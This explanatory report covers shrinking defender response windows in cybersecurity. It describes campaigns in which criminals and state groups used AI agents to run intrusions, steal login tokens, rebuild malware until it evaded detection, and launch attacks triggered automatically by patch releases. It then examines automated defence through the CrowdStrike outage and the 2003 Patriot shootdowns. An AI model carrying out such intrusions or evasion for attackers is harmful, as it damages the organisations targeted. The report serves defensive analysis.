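A worm repeats the same attack on every machine it can reach. Criminals and spies who want one company's data have usually had to work by hand once they got in, because every network is arranged differently. By the autumn of 2026, AI agents were doing much of that work. Defenders have two windows to respond. One runs from the day a flaw becomes known until attackers first use it, and the other runs from the moment an intruder gets in until they do serious damage.

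### From a known flaw to an attack

Mandiant, a Google business that investigates breaches, measures the time from a patch's release to the first attack on the flaw it fixes. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the mean for 2025 at about −7 days, meaning that attackers were using a flaw, on average, about a week before its patch came out. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so its victims have no patch to install.

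Patching can still protect an organisation when the mean is negative. If attackers used half the flaws 30 days before the patch and the other half 16 days after it, the mean would also be −7, but an organisation that patched within two weeks would be safe from the second half.

The Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by a coalition of security researchers, instead counts from the public disclosure of a flaw. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, the mean time to the first observed exploit fell to a year around 2021 and to a month in 2025. In 2026 it fell below a week and then below a day. It is projected to reach an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028. The Clock and Mandiant measure from different events, so their figures cannot be read as one series, but both indicate that the first window has nearly closed for the earliest victims.

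Zero-days are also becoming more common. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) reports that Google counted an average of eight zero-days used by attackers per month in 2025, 11 per month earlier in 2026, and 22 in August. A single month is weak evidence of a trend, and investigators who look harder will find more zero-days.

Some of the quickest exploits to appear don't work. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, patched two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, Otto reports, but most were useless and probably written by AI. Even when an exploit works, organisations still have time to respond until attackers reach them, although automated searching shortens that time too.

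Organisations have tended to install patches much more slowly than this, taking weeks or months at the time of Code Red and WannaCry. The number of patches is now also growing, because AI helps software makers find flaws in their own products. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that big suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in one update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers, had patched over a thousand in a month. Staff have to test important updates before installing them, so a backlog can build up.

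### From first access to damage

Most of the figures for the second window come from Mandiant and from CrowdStrike (2026), whose software monitors customers' computers for intruders. Both companies sell faster detection and response, so they have a commercial interest in alarming numbers.

| Measure | Earlier | 2025 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time from a criminal's first access to reaching a second machine | About 48 minutes (2024) | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
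| Median time from first access to hand-off to another criminal group | Over 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds | Kutscher |
| Median time an intruder goes undetected | 11 days (2024) | 14 days | Kutscher |

CrowdStrike measures breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised computer to others. It says attackers were 65% faster than in 2024, which means breakout time fell by about 40%. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In another case, thieves began copying data within four minutes of getting in, according to SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026). Breakout is usually not the point of no return, but it makes containment harder because defenders can no longer just disconnect one computer and have to find out how many others are affected.

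The 22-second figure reflects a change in how criminals divide their work, which does not require AI. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and pass their access on to groups that steal data or demand ransoms. In 2022 the second group usually arrived hours later. By 2025 the first group was often installing the second group's tools during the break-in. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that hand-offs occurred in only 9% of the 2025 investigations. The change is still serious for those victims, because a minor alert that used to come hours before the main attack may now be the only warning. Kutscher advises security teams to treat such alerts as urgent.

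Detection has not kept pace. The median time to detection, 14 days, is about 700 times as long as 29 minutes. The true gap is probably smaller, since companies call in Mandiant when something has gone badly wrong, so its data includes few intrusions that staff stopped within minutes. The median also combines very different crimes. Spies, who want to stay hidden, went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, and victims of one espionage tool took almost 400 days to find it. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so by then they can't establish how the intruder got in. But a spy's harm builds up over months, so even a late discovery can prevent some of it.

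Ransomware gangs have meanwhile shortened the time victims have to prevent irreversible damage. A company with good backups could once restore its files after an attack, but Kutscher describes gangs that now destroy the backups too, so the victim must pay or rebuild. Backups that nobody can alter, kept separate from the company's main accounts, would restore some of the lost time without anyone having to react faster. They would not help with stolen data, which can't be taken back once it has left the network.

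### Campaigns run by AI agents

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using AI to run an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations. The company's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* confirms a handful of successful intrusions. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone criminals, had adopted the same approach. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or directed the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what it had stolen.

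The clearest timings come from intrusions by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. In one intrusion at a business software company, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another, they started with a single stolen developer token, which works in place of a password, and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later.

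One affiliate broke into a software supplier and took the data of about 200 of its customers. It then collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, or about one set a minute. AI agents did nearly all of this work. Even a supplier that noticed the break-in on the first day would have had little time to warn each customer to cancel its tokens.

A Russian espionage group used AI to shorten the time that defenders' countermeasures remained effective. When security companies add new malware to their detection lists, attackers have traditionally had to stop and build something else. This group's AI agents checked whether security products recognised its tools and, if so, rebuilt them until they went undetected. Anthropic identified more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and the group stole hundreds of gigabytes of data. The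 company concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

Google's analysts believe that Russian-speaking hackers went further and ran the first attack with no person involved at any stage. According to Otto, the hackers' system watched for patches to widely used software, identified the flaw each patch closed, and attacked that flaw automatically. The release of a patch, meant to help defenders, thus also triggered the attack. Data on the hackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. CyberInsider reports that Google's tracker for the third quarter of 2026 includes a criminal who built and launched a large operation to steal login details in less than six hours.

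Anthropic calls its cases the most notable it has found, so they are better evidence of what AI-run attacks can achieve than of how common such attacks are. Anthropic and Google both sell AI models, so their reports of dangerous attacks also advertise how capable the technology is. Still, Anthropic could see the attackers' instructions as well as the damage, and outside investigators rarely see both.

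It could also cut the attackers off because they were using its service, much as an exchange can halt trading in its own market. But this control is incomplete. One ShinyHunters affiliate carried on for about three weeks using a stolen key to an AI service, and the system that Google found relied partly on models running on the attackers' own machines, which no AI company can switch off.

### Faster and cheaper, but not novel

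On 24 November 2026 the NCSC, which has no security product to sell, said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining agent software written for security testing with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with access bought from illegal resellers. Compared with people working without such tools, the agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned at once from failed attempts and cost little to run.

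The NCSC found that the AI-assisted intrusions exploited no new kind of weakness and gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agents were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. But an agent can find in minutes a forgotten password or unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

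Only three weeks earlier, officials launching the NCSC's annual review had said that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the large number of newly discovered flaws. Both statements can be true, because attackers can use AI more often without causing more breaches overall. The November finding establishes that AI-assisted attacks have become more frequent, but it does not quantify the extra damage.

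The attackers in Anthropic's hacking cases did not use its strongest models. In April 2026 the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. Better exploitation matters most to defenders just after a patch comes out, when the flaw is public and the remaining work is to turn it into an attack.

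AI capabilities have kept rising since that review. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC told organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

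### Hutchins's objection

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry, rejects the claim that AI has brought attacks up to "machine speed", because they have run at that speed for decades. On MalwareTech in September 2026, he recalled that the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours in 1988. Before chatbots existed, criminals had also automated personal replies. Emotet, a criminal network that had infected 1.6 million systems by early 2021, replied to unanswered messages in victims' mailboxes. Anyone who connects an empty server to the internet today will probably see hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts a day.

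Language models are also slower than conventional malware. Hutchins estimates that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". If ordinary code already acts faster than people can respond, slower automation can hardly be what closes the decision window.

Hutchins, who has studied criminals' systems from the inside for over a decade, adds that most criminals were not yet using generative AI because they could buy better ready-made tools from other criminals. He thinks press coverage exaggerates the trend because every attack involving AI makes headlines, unlike ordinary attacks. One widely publicised "first AI-powered ransomware" turned out to be a university research project that no criminal had used.

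flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* concludes that preparing for intrusions works better than reacting to them. It recommends protecting stored passwords, giving each machine its own administrator password, dividing a network into separate parts, replacing credentials, and quarantining suspect machines automatically. All of these defences are older than the current AI models. Apart from the quarantine, they are in place before an attack starts and work at any speed, so they can confine even an intruder capable of a 27-second breakout to the first machine.

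Mandiant's evidence for 2025 supports him. Kutscher blames the vast majority of breaches on basic human and organisational failures, and does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches became the direct result of AI. The flyingpenguin reply agrees with his defences but says he uses figures selectively, because he accepts CrowdStrike's breakout times as solid yet dismisses the 89% rise in AI-enabled attacks that CrowdStrike took from the same data. His claim about what most criminals use also soon became dated, since he published it on 3 September, at the start of the rise that the NCSC described in November.

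### Steps that used to wait for a person

Hutchins compares language models with ordinary code, but in an intrusion that needs judgement, the model mostly does work that a person would otherwise do. Suppose such an intrusion has ten steps. In each, a program runs for one minute, and a skilled attacker then spends 50 minutes reading the results and choosing what to do next. The whole intrusion takes eight and a half hours. Making the programs ten times as fast saves only nine minutes. If a language model makes each choice in two minutes, which is slow for a computer, the intrusion takes half an hour.

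These numbers are invented, but the pauses were real and helped defenders. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* makes the same point in discussing Google's findings, saying that defence depends partly on the time attackers lose between tasks. A worm could use only the weaknesses its author had foreseen, because the author had to plan every step in advance. Agents can adapt to an unfamiliar network, and Anthropic says that an obscure set-up no longer offers much protection.

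Skilled attackers are also scarce, and each can concentrate on only a few victims at a time. Someone running agents can attack many networks at once, including at night and on holidays. This probably matters more than the time saved on any one victim, because small organisations that were never worth an expert's time become worth attacking when an attack costs only a few dollars of computing.

So Hutchins is right about the history, but that history doesn't show that AI changes little. This objection weakens his account of the threat more than his advice on defence. The NCSC, which takes the rise in AI-assisted attacks seriously, recommends much the same preparation as he does.

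### The case for automatic defence

Preparation will sometimes fail, and then a person or an automated system has to respond. The Cipher Brief piece argues that however much AI speeds up the gathering and sorting of evidence, a defence still runs at human speed if a person has to make the decision. A defender who keeps that step loses to an attacker who has removed it.

The lateness formula from the first section can estimate how often a response will come too late. Suppose an alarm sounds five minutes after an intruder gets in, and the intruder reaches a second machine after 29 minutes, leaving 24 minutes to respond. With a σ of 0.5, a team with a median response time of 40 minutes will be late about 85% of the time, and a team with a median of 20 minutes will be late about 36% of the time. Software that disconnects a machine within ten seconds of the alarm will almost never be late for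 this intruder, but it will be too late for one who reaches a second machine in 27 seconds, before the alarm sounds.

Beginning a repair within 20 minutes is ambitious. Mo Cashman, chief technology officer of the security company Trellix, told a conference in November 2026 that his team had sometimes begun a partial repair that quickly when it had already installed its tools at the client. The Jerusalem Post's *AI-powered hacking demands response within minutes, cybersecurity experts warn* also reports that he recommends identifying an attack within 15 minutes, understanding it within two hours, deciding what to do within four, and acting within four to 72. If those times all count from the start of the attack, the decision could come an hour after the ShinyHunters affiliates had taken full control.

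Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, explains why defenders can't simply copy attackers' automation. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and little is lost when it fails. A defender's program often gets no such signal, and it acts on the live systems it is supposed to protect, so a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the same kind of damage as an attack. In a post quoted by Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Chismon writes that a disaster caused by a defender may look the same to a company's directors as one caused by an attacker, except that "the board can’t shout at an attacker over the phone". A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a failure of this kind in July 2024.

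The NCSC is developing AI agents for Britain's networks, and FutureScot reports that some are intended to detect and contain breaches at machine speed. Chismon does not rule out automation, but he considers safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem and tells organisations not to wait for it.

### Reversible and irreversible actions

One proposed compromise is to let software take reversible actions alone and leave irreversible ones to people. *Speed Is a Trap*, a blog post by the company Seampoint, would let software block an internet address, for example, but require a named executive to sign for anything irreversible. The Cipher Brief piece proposes a similar division and would also separate contained effects from those that can spread. myITforum's *AI-Orchestrated Attacks and the New Reality of Machine-Speed Intrusions* (2026) favours narrow actions that people have approved in advance,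 such as isolating one computer or cancelling one login session.

A rough calculation shows why the line makes sense. Let p be the probability that an alarm is genuine, L the loss that isolating the machine would prevent, and C the cost of isolating it. Acting at once is worthwhile when

p > C ÷ L

Suppose a breach would cost $1 million. If taking an employee's laptop offline for an hour costs $200, the software should act even if only one alarm in 5,000 is genuine. If the machine runs a hospital's patient records and an outage costs $600,000, the software should act only when the alarm is at least 60% likely to be genuine, and it may be worth the risk of waiting a few minutes for a person to check. If the action is reversible, someone can correct a false alarm before the cost grows large, but an action like wiping a server incurs its full cost immediately.

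Whether an action can be undone depends on the setting as well as the command. Reconnecting a hospital server takes a moment, but it doesn't restore the treatment a patient missed while the server was off. Small actions also add up. A program allowed to isolate any single laptop could isolate ten thousand after one bad update to its detection rules, and an attacker who learned what triggers it could set it off on purpose.

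For these reasons, reversibility is only one of five things the NCSC asks defenders to judge before automating an action. The others are the action's reach, its impact, how critical the affected system is, and how predictable the result will be. A cap on reach would deal with the ten thousand laptops. The software could isolate, for example, 20 machines an hour and then need a person's permission to continue. A fast worm might spread faster than the capped software could isolate machines, so the right number depends on how well the network's internal divisions contain it.

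The evidence is good enough to justify automatic containment of this narrow kind. Breakout times are short even if CrowdStrike's average is somewhat too low, and isolating a laptop by mistake does little harm. The software also doesn't need AI. Hewlett-Packard's throttle used a simple counting rule in 2003, and automatic quarantine is on Hutchins's own list. The case for letting AI agents defend a whole network unsupervised is much weaker, because it rests mainly on attackers' speed and hardly at all on tests of how often such agents make damaging mistakes.

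Some irreversible or very costly steps may still be urgent, such as cutting a whole company off from the internet while thieves are copying its data. A person can make that decision in a minute or two only if the company has already settled who may make it, what evidence they need, and how to reach them at any hour.

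## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The file was for Falcon, a product that companies install to catch attacks their own staff would be too slow to stop. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but many of the crashed computers could not download the correction, and technicians spent days repairing them by hand. The outage hit airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services, and Geller (2026), a reporter for Cybersecurity Dive, calls it the largest IT outage in history.

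### The missing 21st value

Falcon runs a program called the sensor on each computer that monitors what other programs do. CrowdStrike sends the sensor small files of rules that describe suspicious behaviour. When attackers invent a new technique, the company can write a new rule without changing the sensor's code.

In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor added the ability to watch the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition for rules using this feature listed 21 values to check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This did no harm at first, because the early rules accepted anything as the 21st value and the sensor never had to look for it. In July, as at Knight Capital, a routine change triggered the old fault. One of the two new rules in the July file required a particular 21st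 value, so the sensor looked for the 21st item in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

An ordinary program that makes this mistake usually crashes without taking down the rest of the computer. But this part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, which controls the whole computer. According to Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), security companies want their software there because it can see everything that happens, often works faster, is harder for malware to disable, and can start before the malware does. The drawback is that kernel code can't simply fail and restart.

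CrowdStrike's automatic checker for rule files passed this one because it compared the new rules with the definition, which wrongly specified that the sensor would supply 21 values. Loading the file on a single test computer would almost certainly have exposed the fault, but CrowdStrike had run such a test only in March, with an earlier rule. The company also took confidence from four earlier rules that had worked in March and April, but these were poor evidence because none of them had used the 21st value.

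### Why every customer got the file at once

In a staged release, a company sends new software to a small group first and widens the group only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike already released its sensor this way, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). New versions went to its own computers, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rule files skipped all of these steps. Customers who ran an older sensor still received the July file immediately if the sensor was version 7.11 or later.

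Speed was one reason, because a rule against a new attack is most useful on the first day. CrowdStrike also thought of the rules as data. According to the review, the file was "not code or a kernel driver", which is accurate, but a computer can still crash when it reads a data file. Microsoft's certification tests also couldn't cover rules that CrowdStrike wrote later, because it submitted each new sensor with the rule files it had at the time.

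The July file was meant to gather data on *possible* new attack techniques, so delaying it by several hours would probably have reduced customers' protection very little.

Google made a similar mistake a year later. On 12 June 2025 a fault in the system that authorises requests to Google Cloud disrupted more than 70 services for seven hours, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). Google had released the faulty code region by region, but *Software is infrastructure* (2025) quotes Google's explanation that the code did nothing until a certain kind of policy change arrived. The staged release therefore did not reveal the fault. Google did not stage the policy change that triggered it, and its database copied that change around the world.

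### 78 minutes and eleven days

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 28 February 2024 | CrowdStrike releases sensor 7.11, which contains the mismatch |
| 19 July, 04:09 | CrowdStrike releases the faulty rule file |
| Probably within minutes | The first computers crash |
| 19 July, 05:27 | CrowdStrike withdraws the file |
| 20 July | Microsoft estimates that 8.5 million computers are affected; airlines are still recovering |
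| 30 July, 00:00 | About 99% of Falcon's Windows sensors are online again |

CrowdStrike's preliminary review does not give the time of the first crash or when the company's staff noticed the problem, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 78 minutes passed before detection and how much went to the response. The first crashes must have come quickly, because a sensor with the new file failed the next time Windows notified it of a message between programs, and programs exchange such messages constantly.

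*The 21st Field* (Tokar, 2026) points out that the 78 minutes measure how long CrowdStrike distributed the file, not how long the outage lasted. A computer that was switched off or offline until 05:27 never received the file. The release came just after midnight in New York and early in the morning in western Europe, which probably spared many office computers there, but it was early afternoon in Sydney.

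An online computer passed the point of no return when its sensor loaded the file. The sensor had saved the file to disk, where it remained after a restart. Falcon also loads early in the start-up process, to catch malware that does the same, so a computer could crash again before it could download the correction. Many computers kept restarting or stopped at a recovery screen. The crashes did not destroy the files on them, but hospitals and airlines could not recover the hours they lost.

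If the 8.5 million crashes had been spread evenly over the 78 minutes, about 109,000 computers would have crashed every minute. Even if people had found the problem and withdrawn the file within ten minutes, which would have been very fast, over a million computers would still have crashed. The true number would probably have been higher, because computers that were already online probably received the file early.

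Repair was much slower than the damage because it often needed a person at each machine. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google* describes the fix, which was to start Windows in safe mode, which loads only the essentials, and delete the faulty file. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* covers a complication with Microsoft's disk encryption. On an encrypted computer, a technician might first have to find and type in a long recovery key.

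Suppose a company has 10,000 crashed computers and 50 technicians, and each repair takes 15 minutes. The repairs would take 50 hours of nonstop work, even if nobody had to travel. Backup computers protect a company only if they fail for different reasons than the main ones, and any that also ran Falcon would have loaded the same file at about the same time.

CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) says that many systems were back within hours. The figure of 99% after nearly eleven days covers all of Falcon's Windows sensors, including those that never crashed, so the share of crashed sensors still missing could have been higher than 1%. If a third of all sensors had crashed, for example, 3% of those would still have been missing. But the number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the true shortfall may have been close to zero.

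### Where the 8.5 million comes from

The figure is an estimate that Microsoft published the day after the crash in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), without explaining its method. Microsoft can't have simply counted crash reports, because it wrote a week later that it collects only a sample of them, from customers who agree to send them. TechTarget reports that CrowdStrike used the same number, but CrowdStrike may just have been repeating Microsoft's estimate.

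Microsoft also said that this was less than 1% of all Windows computers, which implies a total of more than 850 million. That total is plausible, so the estimate is probably about the right size, though it isn't an exact count. "Affected" could include computers that recovered after a restart, so the estimate shouldn't be read as the number that needed a visit from a technician.

Although the percentage of machines affected was small, much depended on them, because large organisations buy Falcon for their most important systems. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) gives losses of $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, and cites estimates of up to $10 billion worldwide, or roughly $1,200 per computer. In May 2025 a court in Georgia allowed Delta Air Lines to proceed with a negligence suit against CrowdStrike.

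### What a staged release costs

If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of these computers and waited two hours, the same 78-minute response would have stopped it after about 85,000 computers had crashed, instead of 8.5 million. But the other 99% would have received every new rule two hours later. Attackers can do a lot in that time, as the intrusions of 2025 and 2026 show.

A rough calculation suggests that the wait is usually worth it. Suppose that one rule file in 1,000 would cause a $10 billion outage if CrowdStrike released it to everyone at once. The expected loss is then $10 million per file. If a staged release catches such faults, and a serious breach costs $1 million, staging pays off as long as the delay allows fewer than ten extra breaches across all customers. Delaying a rule that only gathers data should allow almost none. But two hours would be far too long to wait for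 a rule that blocks a worm like Slammer. A company could keep a faster route for such emergencies, but it would then be sending its least tested files through that route when its staff are under the most pressure.

Staging also works much better for some faults than for others. The July fault was well suited to it because it crashed computers almost immediately. A crashed computer may be unable to report the problem, so the company has to watch for computers that stop reporting. A fault that appears after a week, or only on hospital equipment that isn't in the first group, would get through. Staging also depends on some customers receiving updates early. If every customer chose to receive them late, the early group would be too small to reveal much, and the delay would be wasted.

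### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

By 25 July, CrowdStrike had fixed the immediate fault by adding a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It also began testing every new rule file before release. CrowdStrike vice president Adam Meyers told a US House subcommittee that the company now releases rules to gradually larger groups and can withdraw them if a problem appears early, SecurityWeek reported.

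CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes further changes. Customers can set different schedules for test machines and critical systems, or stay on one version of the rules. The sensor can also detect that its computer is crashing repeatedly and switch it to safe mode without human help. This last change is the most relevant to the July 2024 failure, because the response no longer depends on the computer reaching the internet between crashes. The review gives no figures on how many bad files the staged releases have caught or how many computers have recovered by themselves, so the results are hard to judge from outside.

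Since April 2025, Microsoft has made security companies meet new requirements to keep their right to sign antivirus drivers, which is its approval for software that runs in the Windows kernel. Microsoft also said it would require these companies to release updates gradually. David Weston, a Microsoft security executive, told SecurityWeek that Microsoft could withdraw its approval from a company that ignored its rules on safe releases. He considered gradual release the best tool for preventing outages, and thought that whether software runs in the kernel was "a much smaller part of the problem".

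That seems right for prevention, but moving software out of the kernel could make a failure much less damaging. On 17 November 2026, Microsoft released a platform that lets security products do more of their work outside the kernel (*What's next*, 2026). CrowdStrike plans to support it in Falcon in early 2027, but to "augment" its kernel protection, not to replace it. Experts Geller interviewed in March 2026 had warned that security software outside the kernel would be slower and easier for malware to attack, and might detect a malicious program only after it had started. The platform addresses part of this concern, since products can use it to block activity as well as observe it. How well it withstands attacks will become clear only once large customers use it.

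Microsoft has also tried to make repair possible without a visit to each computer. *Preparing for what's next* (Microsoft, 2025) describes Quick Machine Recovery, which the company released in August 2025. When a widespread fault stops computers from starting, they fall back to a small recovery system, and Microsoft can send a repair to it over the internet. At the time, this worked over a wired connection, and Microsoft planned to add company Wi-Fi. If it works as described, the point of no return moves much later for many computers, because one company can correct them all at once. But the repair is itself an automatic change to many computers, so a bad repair could spread in the same way. Microsoft was testing a way for companies to approve these repairs first, which would bring back some of the delay.

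None of this has ended large shared failures. At Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, a faulty update to the system that protects websites from bots caused another worldwide outage. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) compares it with CrowdStrike's because a defensive system again caused the damage. On 12 and 13 November 2026, Microsoft's own core products failed for about 24 hours, according to *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic service outage* (McGreevy, 2026). *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Microsoft traced the failure to a months-old Windows defect and to problems during recovery. It also raises the concern that critical security alerts may not reach customers during such an outage.

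## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

Like the CrowdStrike update, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system harmed what it should have protected. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down a British Tornado bomber on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 fighter on 2 April, killing three aircrew. Both times, the Patriot crew's screen showed an incoming enemy missile, and the crew had at most about a minute to find out that this was wrong.

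### Why missile defence leaves only seconds

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where soldiers watch what the radar picks up. The computer classifies each object by how it flies and whether it identifies itself as friendly. In semi-automatic mode, the operator is "in the loop", and the system fires only if the operator approves. In automatic mode, the operator is "on the loop", and the system fires unless someone stops it.

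John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for over 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the radar picture is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode, but in the 1991 Gulf War the units needed it against Iraq's Scud missiles, which came too fast for an operator to control each step.

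Iraqi missiles flew at up to three times the speed of sound, according to Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, a report by a television journalist who accompanied a Patriot unit. That is about 1 km a second. Suppose the radar picks up a missile 60 km away, and the battery must destroy it at least 15 km away. The missile covers the 45 km in between in 45 seconds. An interceptor that also averages 1 km a second needs 15 seconds to reach the meeting point, and the computer might need 10 to establish the track. That leaves the crew

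(60 − 15) ÷ 1 − 15 ÷ 1 − 10 = 20 seconds

If the missile flies twice as fast, the crew has −2.5 seconds to decide, so even an instant decision comes too late. A jet flying at 0.25 km a second would leave 155 seconds. When the computer misclassifies a jet as a missile, the crew therefore also believes it has much less time to check the classification than it really does.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 am local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. A Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply.

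The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* gives them less than ten seconds, and cites the case in proposing a five-second minimum before strikes that a machine recommends. The board's figure is probably more reliable, because the board had witness statements and the jet's data recorder.

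Scharre writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that the Patriot battery was in semi-automatic mode, so an operator had to approve the launch, and did. Both men in the Tornado died instantly. US investigators concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the rules for self-defence and found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

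The British board found that several safeguards had failed before the Tornado appeared on the screen:

| Safeguard | What had gone wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Classification rules | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just Iraq's, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet |
| Encrypted IFF | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado's had a fault that its crew did not know about |
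| Unencrypted IFF, which all coalition aircraft used | The battery did not have the codes loaded |
| Links to other units | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbour |
| Flight routes | Planners had not taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account |
| Training | Crews had practised recognising generic threats, not false alarms |

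The board concluded that a reply to the encrypted signal would have prevented the shootdown. The missing codes may have mattered less, because the most likely fault in the Tornado was a failed power supply, which could have stopped both kinds of reply. The RAF had a procedure for flying without IFF, but pilots could use it only if they knew their IFF had failed.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but would not fire until someone returned the launchers to ready. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before each launch. This precaution contributed to the next shootdown.

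Just after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to their ship over the Karbala area, where intelligence officers had predicted attacks with chemical missiles. One Patriot battery reported an incoming missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and calculated that the battery itself was the target. The battalion's command centre had the same track. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes US Central Command saying that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident".

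An officer at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". In Hawley's account, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired a few seconds later and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Central Command described the order as one to launch, which was its effect in automatic mode.

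An E-3 radar plane had reported both jets as friendly, but the Patriot system classified them as unknown and did not link its own tracks to the E-3's, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy. Riggs's Army sources said that pressing one tab would have shown whether the object was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but no one checked before the interceptors were launched.

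An operator can abort a Patriot missile after launch, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had not done so. Hawley thought the recommendation relied on hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command decided against any punishment.

The Army also had earlier warnings. Weeks before the invasion, Riggs was in the unit's command post in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" at soldiers watching a missile symbol. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

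Experts disagree about what was on the screen on 2 April. CNA and Central Command say the system mistook the jet itself for a missile. Hawley says radar interference created a track where there was no missile, and the interceptor's seeker then found the jet nearby. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes a fault that might reconcile the two accounts. When Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false missile track. If this happened, the batteries' agreement did little to confirm the track, because having several radars on one jet had caused the error. According to Riggs, the battalion's data recorders were broken, so the question may never be settled.

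### Would more time have saved them?

The British board gives the best evidence that time mattered. It found that if the Patriot crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the jet's flight path changed. The crew would not have needed to work anything out while they waited.

Riggs's sources describe a similar incident on 2 April. Officers at a battery about 100 miles behind the front saw the second F/A-18's classification change from unknown object to missile. They were ordered to launch, but they had more time, so they waited to examine the flight data and spared the jet. The supposed missile also didn't appear to be aimed at them, which must have made waiting easier.

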